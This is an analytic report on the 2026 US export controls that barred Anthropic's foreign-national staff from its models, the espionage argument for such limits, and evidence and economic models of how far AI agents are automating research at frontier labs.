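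Egan was writing on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer its legal basis. He described the is-informed power as covering activities that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick instead cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technology. This makes the order's scope look even odder, because a rule about military intelligence users in those countries is a poor reason to stop a Canadian at Anthropic from using a model.

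The case for the order is that officials who fear a serious leak should act first and argue about the details later. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes this as the system working as designed, since export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology. But acting quickly had a drawback. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the law didn't require a review, but one would have given officials elsewhere in government a chance to ask how the order would affect foreign researchers.

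A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing that using a model over the internet isn't a release. The controls ended a week later, leaving the legal question open.

The law is clearest on model weights, which is also where it affects researchers most. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that weights are the best fit for export controls. Because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model, a control on weights alone would hardly affect customers, but it would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If a court had ruled that customers could use Fable 5 freely, the government might still have been able to bar foreign staff from accessing the weights.

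### What happened to the foreign staff

The order barred Anthropic's foreign national employees from using Mythos 5 for 14 days (about ten working days) and Fable 5 for 18 (about twelve). It didn't apply to employees with green cards, so Chow's statement that it extended to "foreign-born" employees is too broad.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, but there is no public figure for how many. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, the company declined to confirm details about individual staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) noted that the company's October filing to sell shares did not give the number of foreign staff.

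The public doesn't know what work stopped. Someone who used Fable 5 to write code could have gone back to an older model and lost a little time, but someone whose job was to test or improve Fable 5 itself would have lost much more. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. For example, if a foreign national had led the work on Fable 5's safeguards, the order would have delayed the repair it was meant to force.

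We also don't know whether Anthropic's American employees kept using the models. The order allowed it, and a company knows which of its workers need visas, even if it can't check every customer's nationality. Anthropic might have kept the models running for American staff, in which case foreign researchers would have fallen behind their colleagues, or it might have switched the models off for all staff to be safe.

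### The espionage argument and its reply

Apart from concerns about jailbreaks, one argument for restricting foreign staff is the risk of theft. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and a rival who got them would save the enormous cost of training it. Research methods are harder to protect, since an experienced researcher can remember many of them.

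Relatives abroad make this risk worse. Wei may be entirely loyal to his employer, but his parents live in Nanjing. If Chinese officials told them that their safety depended on his help, he might give it and might be too frightened to tell the company. A background check when he was hired would have found nothing, because no one had threatened his family yet. An American colleague with parents in Ohio is much less exposed to this kind of pressure.

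Still, the deemed-export rule is badly suited to it. Once Wei has a green card, the rule no longer applies to him, though his parents haven't moved. The June order was even less suitable because it also covered people from friendly countries. A foreign lab can also copy part of a model's ability without help from staff, and Anthropic has often accused labs such as DeepSeek of doing this through distillation.

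The reply to the espionage argument is that losing the researchers would do more harm than the thefts prevented by excluding them. Rozenshtein thinks a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American labs to recruit the foreign talent they need, and so would threaten the country's lead in AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports a customer-side objection that broad limits can "fracture teams" and slow security repairs. Researchers who leave because of such a rule may also join a competitor abroad, taking much of what they know with them.

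Suppose a lab employs 200 foreign researchers and one of them would pass secrets to a foreign government. Barring all 200 would stop that leak, but the lab would lose the work of 199 people who had done nothing wrong. The lab could instead let only 20 employees, of any nationality, copy the model weights, and record each copy. This would also guard against Americans who steal for money. It would do less to protect research methods, because more of the staff need to know them.

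The reply is convincing against a ban on all foreign staff, but less so against strict limits on a few sensitive jobs. A single theft of weights could give away a whole model, so even a small risk may justify denying some people access to them. A rule against Chinese nationals alone is the hardest to judge. Those with family in China are probably the most exposed to pressure from Beijing, but Chinese-origin researchers make up at least a third of the leading AI researchers in the United States. Many now have green cards or citizenship, so the rule would miss some of the people it was aimed at while driving away newcomers.

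Lutnick doesn't seem to have been mainly worried about Anthropic's staff. On June 26 he gave its foreign employees access to Mythos 5, while the public still couldn't use Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. He would hardly have given those employees access first if he had thought they were likely to be spies.

### The Pentagon dispute and the warning about visas

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration by June. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never publicly given to an American company, according to Rahman. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement, not over its foreign staff. At a hearing in May, appeals judge Karen Henderson said she saw no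 evidence that the company had acted maliciously, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

That history makes it harder to know why the government issued the June order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. But the jailbreak report came from one of Anthropic's business partners, and officials lifted the controls within three weeks, when they could have kept them much longer if their only aim had been to punish the company.

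In October, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel," along with selective investigations and licensing restrictions. It had also written in its prospectus that measures like the June controls could recur and harm its reputation with current and prospective employees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

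Anthropic did not report that any visa action had yet been taken, but the government has ways to act against the foreign staff of a single company. Rahman reports that it has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a certification programme that some workers must go through before getting a green card. A visa action could also do more harm than the June order. Without Fable 5, Wei would have had to use another model, but if he lost his visa he could have to leave the country.

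### What 18 days can tell us about dependence

The episode is weak evidence about how much Anthropic needs foreign researchers, because nobody had to leave and everyone could keep using older models. If 200 employees each got a tenth less done over the twelve working days, Anthropic would have lost 240 days of work, about what one person does in a year. The loss could have been larger if a few of those affected were doing work that nobody else could take over, but their names and jobs aren't public.

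Customers lost both models at the same time, which makes the effect on staff even harder to isolate. Any delay to Anthropic's work in June could have come from the negotiations, the lost business or the hurried effort to satisfy the government.

The order is more informative about how officials behaved. On June 12, Lutnick specifically included Anthropic's foreign employees, though he could have exempted them, so a fear of losing foreign researchers evidently didn't stop him. He exempted them two weeks later, but his stated reason was that Anthropic had put appropriate safeguards in place, and he gave the same exemption to foreign employees of the other approved organisations. He may have cared about keeping researchers, or he may just have seen that companies can't easily use a model that some of their engineers aren't allowed to use.

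The damage would be much clearer if Anthropic published how many foreign employees resigned after June and how many candidates abroad turned down its offers. Even those numbers would mostly reflect reactions to a short scare. If the controls had lasted two years, some foreign staff would have left, and the company would have had to replace them with other people or AI systems.

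## How much AI research the labs have automated, and whom they still hire

AI agents now write most of the code at Anthropic and can monitor training runs at OpenAI, but people at both labs still choose what to study and which results to trust. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running programs and checking the results as it goes. Agents have made researchers more productive, and the labs have kept hiring.

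### One experiment, from question to result

Suppose Meera, who now works at a frontier lab, wonders whether more worked solutions in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. She has to choose this question over many others, design an experiment, write the code, keep the training run going and work out what the result means. AI does far more of some of these tasks than of others.

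Agents contribute least to choosing research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote. That share is weak evidence by itself, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account in interviews for the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed that went into GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

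For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

Agents can already design experiments if someone gives them a clear goal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

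The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Meera's question about mathematics would suit agents fairly well, because she could score the answers. A question such as why a model has become less honest would be harder to give them, because someone would first have to decide how to measure honesty.

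Writing code is the job that has changed most. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures how many lines are added, not how useful they are. Agents are much worse at some kinds of code than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that at OpenAI they failed at 75 percent of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

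The 79 percent in that title is the success rate for monitoring training runs, which people like Meera used to do by checking graphs late at night. Agents are also good at finding out why a run has failed. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in two hours, when the work would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them.

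Interpreting a result and deciding what to do next are harder to measure. In records of its researchers' work with Claude, Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to each of these points and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 percent.

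Those were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Meera would benefit from suggestions that usually improve on her bad choices, but they usually wouldn't improve on her good ones, so she would need good judgment of her own to know when to follow them.

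### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often agents succeed at real research tasks. In October 2026, its agents, working without human intervention, completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They also did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

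| OpenAI's research staff and their agents | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agents' working time for each day a person works | 3.1 days (August) | 5.7 days |
| AI use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 a day (August) | $2,400 a day |

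For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system review the sessions in which researchers used agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, along with any point on its graphs that was based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures use the same bands of hours, so they probably come from a similar method.

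Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because tasks with clear outcomes are likely to be easier for them. A program either runs or crashes, but it may take months to learn whether an agent drew the right conclusion from an ambiguous experiment.

Some of the doubling may come from researchers learning which tasks agents are good at, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed during the year. Suppose researchers gave agents 100 tasks in March and the agents completed 23. If the researchers then learned to hold back 50 tasks that were sure to fail, the success rate would rise to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. But the agents must have improved too, because their daily running time grew elevenfold over the period OpenAI measured, and researchers would hardly have used them so much more otherwise.

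A success rate of 46 percent also doesn't mean that agents do 46 percent of the research, because it leaves out the work researchers kept for themselves. But it counts a task as a failure if a person had to help, even if the agent did nearly all of the work. In the September figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The figure for agents' working time is even easier to misread. If agents work 5.7 days for each day Meera works, she hasn't gained 5.7 colleagues, because several agents may be trying the same thing in different ways and some of their work will be useless. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* made the same point about the August figure, which measured how much work OpenAI was giving to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

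OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. A team of ten that would give up four people for agents must think the remaining six could do at least as much with agents as ten could without them, a gain of about two-thirds per person. The answer may understate the benefit, since people don't like to give up colleagues, even hypothetically. But the median respondent wouldn't have given up most of the team, which suggests the benefit has a limit.

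### The target for March 2028

In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an AI system as good as a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, the company said it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

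The definition includes no required success rate for the intern. Agents that completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October would presumably complete a smaller share of tasks that take several days. A human intern who failed that often would need a lot of supervision, but an intern that cost little and could attempt the same task ten times overnight might still be very useful.

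The goal for 2028 is more ambitious, but OpenAI describes an automated researcher that would work "under human supervision". If OpenAI met the target on time, it would still need people as supervisors, though perhaps far fewer of them. 2028 is very soon by the standards of immigration. A student from India who began a six-year American doctorate in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2032, four years after OpenAI expects to have automated much of the job she was training for.

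### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure the share of its research and development that AI does, counting the work people keep for themselves in the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

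Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. The ratings use a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. At the second-highest level, AI leads the work, meaning it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

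In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, weighted by the time it takes people, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person, and none was fully autonomous.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude did 45 percent of a task in February and 55 percent in August, the task could move from "collaborates" to "leads" with little change for the engineer. Claude might also rate its own work too generously. But even if the true figure were half as high, Claude would have gone from leading almost none of the company's work to leading about an eighth of it in six months.

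OpenAI's 46 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent don't show which company has automated more of its research. Suppose researchers at both labs hand agents tasks that would take half of their working time, and the agents complete half of those tasks unaided. OpenAI's method would give 50 percent and a measure of all work would give 25 percent, for the same degree of automation.

Google DeepMind has published less about its research staff, but Google has released some figures on how its AI performs on tasks inside the company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI can handle at OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the forecast length was 33 times the length OpenAI found in practice and 41 times the length Google found.

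Such a gap makes sense because benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, while a real task may depend on a conversation from last month or on knowing which of two data files is out of date. People may also give agents unusually hard tasks because they have nothing to lose by trying. Naam's comparison is therefore a strong reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend benchmark trends, but it is only weak evidence that progress will be slow at the labs, where the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

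Epoch AI had a similar experience in November 2026, when it gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks that its staff do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How much faster research has become

Agents could do a quarter of a lab's work without speeding up its progress by a quarter, because that work may not be what limits its progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore tried to measure Anthropic's progress directly. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking at the company's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

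METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

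The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The team couldn't run an experiment in which half of Anthropic worked without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

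Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the company's models from mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

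None of this measures how much Anthropic depends on people. If a lab doubles its pace, that shows how much AI adds to its researchers' work. To measure its dependence on those researchers, the lab would have to find out how much progress would slow if half of them left. If AI agents could carry on nearly as well, that dependence would have fallen sharply. If the agents would waste months on bad ideas, each remaining researcher would be worth more than before.

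### Trials, and what researchers believe about themselves

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because people are bad at estimating it.

The best evidence of how badly programmers misjudge AI's effect on their own speed comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but even after finishing, they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

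The models in that trial are now very old, so the slowdown is almost no evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed in 2026. The mistaken beliefs are still relevant, since people haven't changed as quickly as the models. Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many programmers had also become reluctant to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were probably missing. METR concluded that the trial had become a poor way to measure the benefit.

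A better trial inside a frontier lab would be hard to run, because some researchers would have to work without AI agents for weeks. Staff surveys are much easier, but METR (2026) found that an earlier one at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Researchers also disagree about what a fourfold gain would mean, even if it were real. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts both the fourfold gain and this estimate. Its rough guess is that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, so a true fourfold gain would matter a great deal.

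METR's later finding fits Redwood Research's guess better. If AI has really helped to nearly double the pace, either Anthropic's staff became vastly more productive between March and October, or doubling the pace required much less than a fortyfold gain in productivity.

### Why a lab with so many agents still has 5,300 employees

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares, mentions seven co-founders. By September 30, 2026, about five years after they started, the company had about 5,300 employees. Its yearly revenue per employee had risen from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. At the old rate, the same revenue would have required about 25,000 employees.

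Higher revenue per employee doesn't show that Anthropic needs fewer researchers. A model takes about the same research effort whether a thousand companies pay for it or a million, so revenue can grow much faster than staff even without automation. The 5,300 also include people in sales, law and other jobs. OpenAI's numbers are just as hard to interpret, because it calls every member of its research organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build computing systems.

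A lab can need fewer people for each task and still want more people overall. Suppose it runs 100 experiments a month and each takes ten days of a person's time, for a total of 1,000 days of work. If agents reduce the time per experiment to two days, the same 100 experiments need only 200 days. But many experiments that weren't worth ten days of work may be worth two. If the lab now runs 600 a month, it needs 1,200 days of work and has to hire.

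Something like this seems to be happening. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, though it also had more computing power than before. Anthropic's staff do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also says its employees now have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

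Agents also create new work for people, most obviously checking what the agents produce. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, reviewing it became a bottleneck. OpenAI had the same problem with a set of AI-written mathematical results it published on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Anthropic also uses AI for checking. In a test on past changes to its code, an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused problems on Anthropic's website, leaving the rest for people or better AI to catch.

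This growth in demand could stop. If the lab in the example had only enough computing power for 200 experiments a month, it would need 400 days of work, and automation would let it manage with fewer than half of its researchers. So headcount depends partly on how fast labs can buy chips, and a lab might stop hiring because it had run short of computing power rather than because its agents had become highly capable.

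### Pay for the best, and fewer first jobs

Companies were paying a few researchers very large sums before agents could do much research. In 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Such offers are weak evidence of demand for the hundreds of other people who work on a model.

Labs' spending on AI for ordinary researchers is more informative. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 of AI a day at list price, or about $600,000 in a working year, though it presumably costs the company less. A lab that gives someone so much AI to direct has a strong interest in that person's judgment. If Meera chooses a bad question, she now wastes several agents' work as well as her own time. The proposed $103,265 H-1B fee equals the list price of about 43 days of the AI she would use.

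Junior researchers are in a weaker position. Anthropic says its employees usually start with tasks that someone else has specified, then receive a goal and work out the method themselves, and at the most senior level decide which problems are worth solving. Agents are taking over these jobs in the same order. One Anthropic employee praised Claude's work by comparing it with what a junior colleague might have produced in the same time.

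The labs don't break down their hiring by experience in these reports, so the best evidence comes from the wider economy. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records to show that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers held up much better. AI may explain only part of the fall, because technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and interest rates had risen. Frontier labs can also afford to hire brilliant graduates who aren't immediately useful, which most software companies would hesitate to do.

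If labs do hire fewer beginners, they may later run short of experienced people. Researchers at both companies now take many small technical problems to an AI agent instead of a colleague. One Anthropic employee regretted the loss of these requests for help, which had made people more aware of each other's work. Newcomers probably also learned from them. A lab could accept losing this training if it expected AI to have good research judgment before its senior staff retired, but would regret it if that took 20 years.

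This matters especially for foreign researchers, because many of them join a lab straight from an American university. Automation could make these new graduates less valuable to labs, while making the experienced foreign researchers they already employ more valuable. If labs hired fewer foreign graduates, the government might conclude that it no longer needed foreign talent, at a time when losing the senior researchers would do the most harm.

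### Signs that researchers were no longer scarce

Total headcount is a poor sign of how much research a lab has automated, since it can rise because of sales staff or fall because the lab has run out of money. Better evidence would be a lab that let experienced researchers leave without hiring replacements and kept improving its models as quickly as its competitors. One such case could be luck, but several labs doing the same for a year or two, while they kept buying more computing power, would be strong evidence that AI had replaced the people who left.

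Pay should also fall, first for research engineers with ordinary experience and later for the people who set a lab's direction. If it fell only for the engineers, labs would still depend on people, but fewer of them. Pay would have to fall relative to what other skilled engineers earn, because a general slump in technology would lower everyone's pay.

Visa sponsorship is a third test. A lab that no longer needed foreign researchers would stop paying lawyers to get them O-1 visas and green cards, and would have little reason to lobby against higher fees. TechNet's objection to the $103,265 fee suggests that labs still need these researchers, though the association also represents many companies that do no AI research. The number of petitions an individual lab files for experienced researchers would be better evidence, particularly if it fell while the lab's research budget was growing.

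## Economic models of replacing researchers with AI

Economists have to use models to estimate how much a frontier lab's progress would slow without its foreign researchers, because no lab has removed a large share of them to measure the effect. In these models, a lab that loses 30 percent of its researchers could lose 3.5 percent of its research or the full 30 percent, depending on how well AI and computing power can replace people. Nobody has measured that well.

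### If AI can make up for missing people

Economists often treat research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and interpreting a result. In their models, AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest. Jones (2025) used such a model to study how much AI could speed up different fields, from cancer treatment to software design. The gain depends on the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

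The simplest version uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics:

research output = constant × (AI labour)^*f* × (human labour)^(1 − *f*)

If the amount of AI labour stays the same, output is proportional to human labour raised to the power 1 − *f*. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 60 of them foreign-born. If half of the foreign-born researchers leave and the lab can't replace them, it keeps 70 percent of its researchers. If AI does half of the tasks (*f* = 0.5), output falls to the square root of 0.7, or about 84 percent of its earlier level.

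| Share of tasks AI does (*f*) | Loss under Cobb–Douglas | Loss if people are an absolute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 3.5% | 30% |

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026. If leading a task counts as doing it, then under the Cobb–Douglas model losing those 30 people would reduce the lab's output by about 23 percent, and AI had reduced the lab's dependence on them by less than a quarter.

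### If only people can do the rest

The last column of the table assumes that every task is indispensable. Suppose agents can run 2,000 experiments a month, but only people can judge whether a result is real, and each person can judge ten a month. With 100 people the lab gets 1,000 results it can trust, and with 70 it gets 700. Better agents wouldn't help, because the lab already has more experiments than it can judge. But if the agents could run only 500 experiments a month, 50 people could judge them all, and cutting the staff from 100 to 70 would not reduce the lab's output.

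The elasticity of substitution measures where a lab lies between these cases. At zero, one input can't replace the other at all. Cobb–Douglas is the case where the elasticity equals 1. Above 1, the lab could in principle do without one input, and below 1 it always needs some of both.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a middle value of 0.61 for research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The middle value comes from an economic model by Epoch AI and ultimately from studies of how machines replace workers in the wider economy, so it is only a rough guide to AI labs. At 0.61, the loss depends on both how much AI labour the lab has and what AI can do. The next table applies his formula to the lab that loses 30 of its 100 researchers, assuming AI can do 90 percent of the tasks.

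| AI labour, measured in researchers | Loss of research output |
|---|---|
| 900 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 23% |
| Unlimited | 30% |

A lab can therefore become more dependent on its people as it adds agents. When AI labour is plentiful, output is limited almost entirely by the 10 percent of tasks that only people can do. With AI labour worth 100,000 researchers, the lab would still produce about 207 times what its 100 people could produce alone, and 160 times as much after losing 30 of them. A government comparing that output with the past might not mind the loss, but it would mind more if a rival had the same AI and all 100 people, because the rival would produce 29 percent more.

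The lab could also make up for the loss of 30 people by automating more tasks. If AI labour were unlimited, raising the automated share from 90 to about 91.3 percent would be enough. That would take about three weeks at the rate of recent progress Tadepalli estimates.

The estimate of three weeks is hard to believe. Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over research by combining the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI with the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But an agent that can write code for days might not notice that a surprising result comes from a faulty data file, even if an expert could spot this in ten minutes. Tests like METR's have also made AI look far more capable than it has proved on real work at OpenAI and Google. Still, a lab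 that automates new tasks quickly can recover from losing people much sooner than one that has to train their replacements.

### Computing power and researchers

Labs also need computing power to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to determine whether computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. This is a separate question from whether AI can replace people.

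Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If labs responded by buying much more of it per employee, computing power and employees are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. That elasticity means that when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, labs used about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee.

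However, experiments have to grow as models grow. Computing power that could test an idea thoroughly in 2019 may now be too small to show whether it works in a frontier model. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run instead of its raw computing power, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments can't replace each other at all.

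The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their staff counts include people outside research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. When they calculated the price of computing another way, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result similar, but an elasticity below 1 would mean that researchers and computing power are complements, while 2.58 implies that they are substitutes.

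Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, although the two estimates may define research differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results much if the ratio stayed constant over the decade, but a change in it could invalidate them.

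Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### When chips are scarce

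If large experiments and researchers can't replace each other, a shortage of computing power makes an extra researcher less valuable. Suppose each of 100 researchers can plan ten good experiments a month, but the lab has enough chips to run only 700. If 30 researchers leave, the lab can still run 700, but it has to run every plan instead of picking the best 700 out of 1,000. That probably reduces the value of its research by much less than 30 percent.

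The same shortage of chips makes the best researchers more valuable. A lab that can run only 700 experiments gains a lot from someone whose ideas work twice as often as other researchers' ideas. The shortage could therefore end the need for many ordinary researchers while making labs compete even harder for the few outstanding ones, many of whom were born abroad.

Agents may worsen the shortage of computing power, since they plan more experiments and also run on chips themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They also report that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If both trends continue, the number of full-size experiments labs can run will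 fall each year unless they obtain a larger share of the chips.

A lab's spending can give a rough idea of how much it depends on people. If a lab divides its budget to get the most output, a 1 percent change in an input changes output by about 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing models. With a third as the exponent in the Cobb–Douglas formula, losing 30 percent of researchers would reduce research output by about 11 percent, before counting any work AI takes over.

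This probably understates the loss, because the rule works only if a lab can hire as many researchers as it wants at the going rate. If visas or a shortage of talent prevent that, each researcher is worth more to the lab than their pay. The rule also treats all researchers as alike. Labs could improve the estimate by publishing their spending on junior and senior researchers, experiments and AI agents. Outsiders have almost no data on how much labs spend on agents for research.

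### Whether automated research would keep speeding up

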